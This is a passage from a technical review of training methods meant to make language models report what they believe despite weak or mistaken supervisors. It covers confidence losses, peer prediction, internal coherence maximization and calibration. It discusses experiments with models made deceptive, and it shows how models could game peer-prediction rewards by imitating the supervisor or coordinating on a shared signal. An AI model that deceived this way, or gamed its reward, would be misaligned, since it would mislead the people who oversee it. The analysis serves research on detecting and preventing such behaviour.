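For the odd-looking code, a P(IK) above 0.8 would remove the supervisor's label from the loss. If the replacement is a hard label of "true", the best report is 1, which again preserves the model's answer but not its probability of 0.9. The advantage of P(IK) is that it comes from comparing the model's answers with known ones, so using it can in principle filter out the model's confident mistakes.

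Lang and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the accuracies were:

| Training | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, ordinary fine-tuning | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Student, selective method | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
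| Student, true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student less accurate than its supervisor, while the selective method produced a small improvement. With a stronger supervisor, the selective method raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on all three tasks. But training on step 1 alongside the weak labels, without replacing any of them, raised it by 1.9, 1.7 and 0.9 points. Some of the benefit therefore came from extra training on true labels rather than from choosing which labels to use.

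How well P(IK) transfers to new subjects matters more. Lang and colleagues tested how well it separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. After training on ARC alone, the AUROC was 0.89 on SciQ, 0.79 on BoolQ and 0.80 on CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it was 0.48, no better than guessing. However, even training on GSM8K itself gave only 0.69.

Another doubt is that the classifier may have learned partly to tell true statements from false ones. In the researchers' published examples, the three statements with a P(IK) above 99% all propose the correct answer, while the three near 13% all propose a near miss, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. The researchers suggest that near misses may be harder to judge, which could also explain the difference.

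### Giving less weight to improbable labels

A loss can favour the model's initial view without using its predictions as a target. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study fine-tuning on written demonstrations, such as worked solutions to maths problems, where the loss scores each word in turn. They use the same family of losses as generalized cross-entropy, and mainly compare log loss with the linear loss 1 − f, where f is the probability the model gave to the word in the demonstration. On a true-or-false question, the linear loss is the absolute error.

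Log loss and the linear loss differ in how strongly each example changes the model. If the model gives the labelled word probability f, the gradient on that word's score before it is turned into a probability has size 1 − f for log loss and f(1 − f) for the linear loss. Li and colleagues also test a version of log loss that leaves out every word with a probability below 0.2.

| Probability f on the label | Log loss | Linear loss | Log loss with cutoff |
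|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The linear loss gives almost no weight to the labels the model considers least likely. On the odd-looking code, a model that reports 0.9 assigns a probability of 0.1 to the usual label, "false". Averaged over the supervisor's labels, the gradient that lowers the log odds of the model's report has a size of 0.7 under log loss and 0.054 under the linear loss.

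The linear loss pushes the report in the same direction as log loss, but more slowly, and would eventually drive it to zero, the rounded label forecast. If training adjusts the log odds directly in small steps, a report of 0.9 takes about 5 times as long to fall to one half under the linear loss as under log loss, and a report of 0.99 takes about 24 times as long. A confident disagreement may survive a short training run for this reason alone.

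The version with a cutoff ignores every "false" label when the report is 0.9, and the occasional "true" label pushes the report towards 1. A report between 0.2 and 0.8 still moves towards the label forecast. Certainty in either answer has an expected loss of zero, so this loss keeps a confident model at its current answer without rewarding one answer over the other.

Li and colleagues found that the best choice depended on how well the model could already predict the demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy on maths and medical benchmarks, and the share of exact answers on puzzles made of letters drawn in text characters:

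| Task and model | Average f before training | Log loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Maths, DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.76 | 11.1% | 19.1% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2% | 0% |

Model size had a similar effect in general instruction-following. A judge preferred the model trained with the linear loss 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion.

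Most of these demonstrations were meant to be correct, so a higher score does not show that the model resisted a supervisor's mistakes. A worked solution contains many arbitrary choices of wording, and ignoring the unlikely ones may help for reasons unrelated to errors. However, the researchers' proof that the linear loss does better for strong models assumes that enough of the training labels are wrong.

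One of their experiments added a small amount of label noise to OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A 14-billion-parameter model that scored 82% before training reached 91.6% with the linear loss and 27.0% with log loss. With clean labels, log loss did slightly better, at 95.0% against 93.4%. The drop under log loss is surprising, because a few random errors should not change which answer is most common for a given kind of question. The result shows that the linear loss was more robust in that training run, but it provides little evidence about errors that the model can predict.

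### When the model is confidently wrong

All of these methods protect the model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Suppose a statement is true, the model gives it a probability of only 0.1, and the supervisor labels such statements true 80% of the time. With a weight of 0.75 and no warm-up, the confidence loss has stable reports at 0.95 and 0.20, and this model's report settles at 0.20. These numbers exactly mirror those in the hasty reader's case, so the loss protects the model's answer equally in both, even though the supervisor is right here.

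When the model and the supervisor disagree on a true-or-false question, one of them is right. Keeping the model's answer improves on the supervisor only if the model is right in more than half of their disagreements. If they disagree on 20 questions out of 100 and the model is right on 12, following the model gives 4 more correct answers than following the supervisor. If the model is right on only 8, following it gives 4 fewer correct answers. The fall on BoolQ shows that this happens in practice.

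The puzzles are a more extreme case, because training with the linear loss made the models' answers less similar to the correct ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, a similarity score out of 100 fell from 45 to 10, while log loss raised it to 82. Log loss also did better on seven languages that the models knew poorly, including Yoruba and Nepali.

Li and colleagues suggest checking how much probability a model gives to the demonstrations before choosing a loss, but warn that confidence may not reflect ability when a model is badly calibrated or hallucinates confidently. Low probability on a weak supervisor's labels is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability to answer or may favor correct answers over the supervisor's errors. A more direct test is to take questions with known answers, find those on which the untrained model and the supervisor disagree, and count how often the model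 is right. The count is informative only if those questions resemble the ones the supervisor cannot judge.

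## Rewarding answers that predict other answers

A loss that reinforces a model's own prediction also reinforces its mistakes, because it compares each answer only with itself. Some objectives instead compare the answer with other models' answers to the same question, or with the model's own answers to other questions. These objectives do not need a supervisor's label, so they do not automatically reward the model for predicting that label. But they reward answers that fit together, and answers can fit together for reasons unrelated to the truth.

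### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Economists have studied this problem for ratings of restaurants, products and research proposals, where there may be no correct answer to check a rating against. Paying raters for agreeing with each other discourages them from reporting unusual experiences. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, illustrate this with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. Even after a buyer has a bad experience, there is a 0.54 probability that the next buyer will have a good one, so a buyer who is paid for agreement does best to report a good experience.

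Peer prediction uses each rater's report to forecast the next rater's report, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. The forecast probability that the next report will be good is 0.54 after a report of a bad experience and 0.71 after a report of a good one. A rater who had a bad experience also believes this probability is 0.54, so their expected log score is −0.69 for reporting honestly and −0.75 for lying (higher is better). Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning it is each rater's best choice as long as everyone else reports honestly too.

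The organiser must know all these probabilities, and the raters must have no other relevant information. Miller and colleagues warn that a rater who knows more about the other raters may distort a report to produce a better forecast. They mention a related hazard, "yes men" who say what they expect the boss to say. A model whose label forecast differs from its belief is in much the same position. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters report the extra information separately.

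In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which does not require the organiser to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The prediction is scored with a proper scoring rule. The answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of the answers to its predicted share, which is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Answers that are more common than people predicted therefore score well.

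Suppose that 30% of readers say the code with the odd-looking line works and 70% say it fails. The readers who say "works" know how easily the line misleads people, so they predict that only 30% will agree. The others predict that 10% will say "works". The geometric average of the predictions for "works" is about 14%, so that answer scores ln(0.30/0.139) ≈ 0.77. "Fails" is less common than predicted and scores −0.18. "Works" scores higher because only the readers who chose it foresaw the majority's mistake. If everyone had predicted the split correctly, both answers would have scored zero.

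Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, show that both methods in effect pay people for mutual information, which measures how much one report reduces uncertainty about another. Distorting or withholding what one knows cannot increase it. They note that Prelec's result needs an unlimited number of people, in which case honest answering is an equilibrium and pays at least as much in total as any other equilibrium. They also prove a limit on such methods. If everybody swaps "true" and "false", the mutual information stays the same, so no truthful method that works without knowing the probabilities in advance can guarantee that honest answers pay strictly more than swapped ones. A few known answers would expose a swap. (Surrogate scoring rules, which use agreement between labellers to estimate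 their error rates, have a similar ambiguity.)

### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, then scores them two at a time:

1. The expert reads the question and gives a probability to the answer that one participant, the target, wrote.
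2. The expert reads the answer from another participant, the source, and gives the target's answer a new probability.
3. The source earns the increase in log probability:

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

The participants take turns in both roles, and each one's final score is its average score as a source. The expert does not have to judge which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the participants. The experiments also gave the expert both participants' answers to a few earlier questions, from which it could learn how they tend to respond.

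In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a geometry problem, which asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, though the obvious one is 3. Somebody who knows the correct answer can guess that other people will say 3, while somebody who says 3 has little reason to expect an answer of 4. Better-informed people can therefore predict less-informed people's answers more easily than the reverse.

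A simple case shows how the score works. Two models answer true-or-false questions, half of which have the answer "true". Each model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. An expert that cannot answer the questions itself starts by giving the target's answer a probability of 0.5. After reading the source's answer, it raises this to 0.68 if the two answers match and lowers it to 0.32 if they differ. The average score is

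0.68 × ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.5) ≈ 0.066 nats.

If both models always answer "true", they agree every time, but their score is zero because the expert learns to predict "true" without help. This is better than rewarding agreement, which would score constant answers higher than honest ones.

### A shared signal can pay better than honesty

Both models could also report the supervisor's opinion. If the expert cannot foresee that opinion, it gives the target's answer a probability of 0.5 before reading the source's answer and 1 afterwards. Each model's reward is then ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats per question, more than ten times the reward for honest answers.

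Yet Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Their theorem assumes a common prior, meaning that participants and experts start with the same probabilities for every combination of answers. It also assumes that each participant has one piece of private information, its personal answer, and reports either that answer or some function of it. Applying functions to the answers cannot increase the mutual information between them, so honesty gets the highest expected score. The example is consistent with the proof because it breaks the second assumption: both models also have the supervisor's opinion, which is not a function of the model's own answer.

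Suppose that the supervisor is right 70% of the time, with errors independent of the models' errors. A model's answer then matches the supervisor's opinion on 62% of questions. The table gives a model's average score when the expert has learned what the other model reports:

| The other model reports | Score for reporting one's own answer | Score for reporting the supervisor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
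| Its own answer | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| The supervisor's opinion | −1.06 | 0.68 |

(In the second row, the expert expects the answers to match with probability 0.99. If it were certain, a single mismatch would carry an infinite penalty.) Each model gets the most reward by using the same strategy as the other. By the theorem, honest answering is still an equilibrium, but imitation is also one, and its reward is about ten times as large.

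Training that starts with honest models might therefore keep them honest, if they rarely imitate the supervisor at the start. If the expert still expects 68% agreement, a model gains by switching to the supervisor's opinion once the other model reports that opinion on more than about 14% of questions.

A better expert could reduce the reward for imitation by predicting the supervisor's opinion from the question, since the source's answer would then add little information. But the expert would have to be about 98.8% sure of that opinion on every question before honest answers earned a higher reward. A weak expert is unlikely to be that sure, but a strong participant that contains a human simulator can forecast the supervisor's opinion on almost any question.

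Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, had already made this objection to peer prediction among people. Students who grade one another's essays can judge quality by reading them, but they can also look at length, formatting or the number of grammatical mistakes, which take almost no effort to observe and look much the same to everyone. Gao and colleagues prove that any method that calculates rewards from the reports alone, without knowing in advance how the information is distributed, has situations in which the honest equilibrium is not the best one for everybody. If careful reading takes effort and observing the cue takes none, there are always situations in which every grader prefers the cue, and the reports alone do not show whether graders used it.

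They recommend comparing a random sample of answers with a trusted grader's and giving the rest a fixed reward. They found that, under mild conditions, this needs no more checks than combining checks with any of the existing peer-prediction methods they examined. The example of the two models shows why. Suppose a checked answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and honest models average 0.8 on these questions while imitators average 0.7. If unchecked answers earn a fixed reward, honest models earn more than imitators at any rate of checking. If unchecked answers earn the peer-prediction score instead, two honest models earn more than two imitators only if the developer checks over 86% of answers. Making a correct checked answer worth 10 instead of 1 lowers this to about 39%, which is still high. On questions that the supervisor cannot judge, a developer may have no trusted grader.

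### Mistakes that the other models share

Peer prediction can reward a false answer even if nobody reports the supervisor's opinion. Suppose the other models misread the odd-looking line as hasty people do and answer "fails" 80% of the time, while one model has learned that the line is harmless. If the expert predicts the usual 68% agreement, that model scores −0.30 on average for "works" and 0.16 for "fails". The score then rewards it for predicting the other models' error instead of the supervisor's opinion. If the expert has learned how the others respond to such code, it predicts "fails" whatever that model reports, and both answers score zero.

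A longer answer may be able to score well while being honest. If it explains why the line looks like a bug and why it is harmless, it gives the expert good reason to expect "fails" from the other models. Qiu and colleagues scored whole answers, including the reasoning, which typically ran to 300 to 1,000 words. But an answer that described only the common mistake, without saying what is true, could help the expert just as much.

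A related problem in the slides is that a model has no incentive to report something no other participant or expert knows. The slides propose using a large and varied group, so that no model can be sure it is the only one with the information. This is also meant to make coordination harder. The slides describe it as more of a heuristic than a robust solution to either problem.

Qiu and colleagues have a second theorem that supports large groups for a different reason. It drops the common prior and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts with varied priors. The number required is

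16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where I₀ limits how strongly any two answers can be related, L₀ limits how far the priors can differ, ε is the most that a participant can gain by being dishonest, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For true-or-false questions with I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 17,500 participants and as many experts. A smaller group might be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it. It also keeps the assumption that each participant has only one piece of private information, so it does not rule out the shared signal.

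### Experiments with peer prediction

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to restore its truthfulness without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a collection of about 37,000 on subjects ranging from maths to law. The expert was SmolLM, a model with only 135 million parameters. The researchers made 120,000 pairs, each containing a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, and trained the less truthful model to prefer the higher-scoring one.

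This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than asking a model to grade each answer directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that nobody had made deceptive.

The result shows that a very weak model can help separate honest answers from deceptive ones when three of the four participants are honest. It does not test the equilibrium, because the researchers built the training pairs from existing answers, so the participants could not adapt to the score or to one another. The damaged model had also been able to answer truthfully before the deceptive fine-tuning, so the experiment tested whether training can restore honesty, not whether it can teach a model to contradict its supervisor.

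A second set of experiments tested which scores distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants in each group were copies of one model and differed only in their instructions. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times as large as the judge, direct grading did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap widened.

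Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who hears from an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant makes little difference. A weak juror depends on the informant, so honest information helps more and false information does more harm.

The advantage of weak experts was less consistent in a more detailed comparison. With Qwen2.5-7B as the participant, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 79% of questions when the expert had 360 million parameters and on 80% when it had 500 million. The figure fell to 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert but was 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

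Honesty under instructions is also different from correctness. In another test, the researchers measured the correlation between each answer's score and whether it was right, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
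| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so the differences between them are more informative than their sizes. With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The comparison with a juror explains why the score might become uninformative, but not why it would favour errors. When the researchers averaged the results by topic, the correlation between score and accuracy also varied, from about 0.8 in maths and biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest choosing an expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers.

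Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models outscored the honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models usually kept their advantage, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. In that setting, a deceptive participant would also have scored higher on the whole by switching to honest answers. This is encouraging, but the deceptive models were only instructed to write convincing falsehoods, not trained to coordinate on a signal that the expert could not predict. Qiu and colleagues say that coordination needs further research.

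In another experiment, the deceptive participant was the question-answering model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues had trained on simulated human approval. Here too, weak experts could distinguish it from the original model. Reviewers later found bugs in that training, so it is less clear how typical the model's errors are.

### Labels that predict one another

A single model can be compared with itself across questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) look for a complete set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model, then fine-tune the model on them. They call the method internal coherence maximization. For a set of questions x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, it tries to maximize

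α · Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other questions and their labels) − number of contradictions.

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how confidently the model can predict each label from the rest. On its own, this would reward giving every question the same label, so the second term penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct, or rating response A better than response B and also B better than A. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

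Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the researchers use a step-by-step search:

1. Give random labels to a few questions, usually eight.
2. Pick another question and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the result if the objective improves. If it gets worse, keep it only with some probability, which falls as the search goes on.

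The search can return to questions it has already labelled, so later labels can correct earlier ones.

With Llama 3 models, fine-tuning on these labels matched fine-tuning on correct labels for judging maths solutions and recognising common misconceptions. It beat fine-tuning on human annotators' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues write that they first thought the results too good to be true, so they repeated the experiments with the correct labels removed from the files, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on another model. The method depended on the model's ability. On the misconceptions, an 8-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse than with correct labels, while a 70-billion-parameter model did about equally well.

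The most relevant test used a task at which models are much better than people. The model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which was more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the pairs used as training examples. The model reached 80% accuracy whether it learned from its own labels or from correct ones, and did worse when it learned from the human labels. As expected, human errors did not limit the result with its own labels, because the objective uses no human labels.

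Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained in the same way from Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on maths and coding. Another reward model assigned the scores, so they show that the assistant was useful by that model's standard, not that it reported its beliefs.

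### Concepts more salient than truth

The objective rewards labels that are easy to predict from one another, whether or not they are true. Suppose a model, given the other labels, assigns each label a probability of 0.9 when the labels are true and 0.95 when they match what a hasty reader would say. Over 1,000 questions, the log probabilities sum to about −105 for the true labels and −51 for the hasty reader's. If neither set contains contradictions, the search favours the hasty reader's labels. Asking for the truth in the prompt can help, but only if it makes the true labels easier to predict.

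Internal coherence maximization can only find concepts that are already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with an arbitrary task. They counted poems that mention the sun as better, then asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it this criterion. The method did no better than chance, because the model's judgments of poem quality had nothing to do with the sun.

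Researchers had found a similar weakness in a forerunner, contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced in 2022. It trains a probe on a model's internal activations for a statement followed by "yes" and then by "no". If the probe gives these two versions probabilities a and b, the loss is

(a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)².

The first term rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. But any feature that is present in one version and absent in the other can make the loss small. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Farquhar and others in which the probe learned to detect whether a statement agreed with a character in the prompt, rather than whether it was correct.

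Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods under conditions they expect in real use. The methods included contrast-consistent search, probes trained on easy questions with known answers, and a method related to internal coherence maximization that takes less compute. In this last method, a model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels as a guide. The models were all versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

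The first challenge added a salient feature unrelated to the truth. Each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's stated opinion was the most distracting of the three features, which is a bad sign for methods meant to avoid imitation.

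The same thing happened without any added text. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were probes that combined many directions in the model's activations.

The second challenge was a training set made up almost entirely of one kind of example. A developer looking for malicious computer commands, for instance, will mostly have harmless ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method trained on them distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on a separate set of easy questions reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On maths problems, contrast-consistent search did about as well or better when every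 training example was wrong, but clearly worse when every example was right.

For the third, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would score the opinions near the middle and keep high and low scores for the maths. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. Equal confidence on both would give 50%, and the share was below 60% for every method, including some that judged the maths well.

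Canavan and colleagues then tried combining several probes, and combining unlabelled data with easy labelled questions. Both approaches helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. They did not test internal coherence maximization or any method that fine-tunes the whole model, so internal coherence maximization might hold up better than the related method that takes less compute. They point out that a failure could easily go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods mainly on questions they don't have correct answers to.

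## Calibration after fine-tuning

A developer who cannot see a model's beliefs can still check its calibration by comparing the probabilities it reports with how often the statements are true. The check requires known answers for only a sample of questions and works with any training method. But good calibration does not establish honesty, since a well-calibrated model may be withholding most of what it knows. An honest model may also be badly calibrated.

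Suppose a supervisor labels 100 statements false, and 30 of them are in fact true. A model that can tell the 30 from the 70 might report on them in several ways:

| Reports | Calibrated to the labels? | Calibrated to the truth? | Brier score against the labels | Brier score against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on all 100 | Yes | No | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 on all 100 | No | Yes | 0.09 | 0.21 |
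| 1 on the 30, 0 on the 70 | No | Yes | 0.30 | 0 |

A model that reports 0 for every statement is imitating its supervisor. If 30% of the statements are true, a model that reports 0.3 for every statement passes any calibration check against the truth, even when it can distinguish the true statements from the false ones. A model that could not distinguish them would honestly report 0.3 too, so the check cannot separate ignorance from concealment.

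A model can report its beliefs honestly and still be poorly calibrated. If it assigns each of 100 statements a probability of 0.9 and only 60 are true, its reports are overconfident.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts reports into bins, takes the gap between the average report and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. For the 300 statements in the first section's calibration table, the ECE is 0 against the truth and about 0.12 against the labels. AUROC measures how well the reports separate true statements from false ones. It is 0.5 for a model that reports 0.3 on everything and 1 for a model that gives every true statement a higher probability than every false one.

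Checking calibration on one kind of question at a time can reveal errors that an overall check misses. Suppose a model imitates the hasty reader and reports 0.2 on code with the odd-looking line, 90% of which works. On that code alone, its reports are off by 0.7. But if such code makes up only 1% of the statements on which the model reports 0.2, and 20% of the others are true, then 20.7% of all those statements are true. That is so close to 0.2 that a developer would miss the error unless they already suspected the odd line and checked that code separately.

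### Why proper losses tend to produce calibration

A proper loss is lowest when every report equals the probability of the scored outcome, but real models rarely reach that minimum. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that calibration requires much less. For any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment that depends only on its report would lower the expected loss.

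If statements reported at 0.7 come true 60% of the time, changing every 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the Brier score on them by 0.01. If they come true 70% of the time, no single replacement for 0.7 lowers the score. A model can therefore be calibrated while its loss is far from the minimum. In the opening example, no single replacement for 0.3 would lower the loss of 0.21. Only an adjustment based on the statements themselves could.

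Neural networks cannot make every possible adjustment, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It limits the adjustments to ones that change gradually with the report, and uses a measure called smooth calibration error:

the largest average value of (y − q) · η(q),

where y is the outcome, q is the report, and η is any function that stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than q does. If no gradual adjustment can lower the Brier score by more than 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1. The researchers suggest that large networks are often calibrated because a few extra layers could make such an adjustment, so training is likely to have found it already.

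This argument is a heuristic, and it fails for some simple models. In one of their examples, false cases are spread evenly from −3 to 1 on a line and true cases from −1 to 3. Logistic regression, which must fit a single S-shaped curve, is badly miscalibrated here. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but the fitted curve has a lower loss. The argument also requires a low loss on new examples. The researchers link the poor calibration of an earlier generation of image classifiers to training that fitted small datasets perfectly. Fine-tuning for many passes over a few thousand labels might cause the same problem.

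Here y is whatever outcome the loss scores, so fine-tuning on a supervisor's labels pushes a model towards calibration to those labels, but less strongly than it pushes the model to imitate the supervisor. Suppose an honest model reports 0.9 on 1,000 statements. Fifty of them concern code with an odd-looking line, and the supervisor labels 20% of those true and 90% of the rest, or 86.5% overall. Changing every report to 0.865 lowers the Brier score by about 0.0012, while changing only the 50 reports to 0.2 lowers it by 0.0245, twenty times as much. A model can therefore be nearly calibrated to its supervisor's labels and still disagree with the supervisor about every piece of odd-looking code.

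### Calibration of answers in words

A language model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris" or "It's Paris", so the probability of any one wording is not its confidence in the answer. To measure semantic calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses to a question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

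The researchers extend the local-optimality result to these groups. A model is calibrated in this sense exactly when it could not lower its log loss by raising or lowering the probability of its most common answer based only on how common that answer is. Because the model writes one word at a time, making such a change requires it to estimate, before it starts, how likely it is to end up at each answer. It does not need to identify the right answer. The researchers therefore predicted good calibration for base models (those with pretraining only) that answer directly, but not necessarily for models that reason step by step or have had reinforcement learning.

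More than 650 runs, on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, largely agreed:

| Model | Answers in a word or sentence | Reasons step by step on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Reliably well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

Accuracy had no visible relation to calibration among the base models that answered directly. The underconfidence comes partly from how the researchers measured confidence. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the same answer and the others reach various different ones, the confidence is 0.6, but on problems like this the most common answer was nearly always right.

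The researchers also tested their explanation directly by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on's predictions were accurate, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

One comparison of training methods used three versions of the same Mistral model. The base version and one fine-tuned on written examples were better calibrated than a third also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Cross-entropy on examples is a proper loss for the text, unlike the DPO objective.

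In these tests, an answer counted as correct if it matched the dataset's answer key. Pretraining, however, scores a model on how well it predicts what people wrote. The two agree on most trivia, but if most writing on a subject repeats a misconception, the same mechanism would calibrate the model to the misconception.

### What a student inherits from a weak supervisor

When a weak model supplies soft labels, its own calibration matters too. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give bounds on how far the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's. Let d be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the supervisor's soft labels and the student's reports. For yes-or-no questions, their theorem amounts to

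|student's ECE − supervisor's ECE| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d)).

With d = 0.01, the two errors could differ by at most 0.10. Both errors are measured against the truth.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose half of all statements are true and the supervisor reports a probability of 0.5 for every one, so its ECE is 0. The student reports 0.51 for the true statements and 0.49 for the false ones. Then d is about 0.0002, and the bound allows an ECE of at most 0.014. But the student's ECE is 0.49, because each report is 0.49 away from the frequency of true statements at that report, which is 1 at 0.51 and 0 at 0.49. The proof wrongly replaces this frequency with the probability of truth given the whole question.

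A similar bound does hold for smooth calibration error, with 2√(1 − e^(−d)) on the right-hand side. Moving the reports by an average of δ can change that error by at most 2δ. In the example the error is about 0.005, because reports of 0.49 and 0.51 count as nearly the same. So a student that closely matches its supervisor's probabilities has roughly the same smooth calibration error. Yet rounding the student's reports in the example gives the right answer every time, even though they closely match the supervisor's.

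Yao and colleagues tested students from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on judging which of two replies was more harmless. The smallest model in each family was the supervisor. These two models had accuracies of 90.95% and 92.45% and low calibration errors of 0.042 and 0.049. With longer training, the students' accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the supervisors' levels, and the largest GPT-2 student eventually became less accurate than its supervisor. A developer who monitored only calibration would have seen it improve steadily while the student was learning to imitate its supervisor.

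### Measured effects of post-training

Several studies from 2026 measure what later training does to calibration against known answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data in three ways. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and measured the probability of "yes". The averages over seven benchmarks were:

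| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

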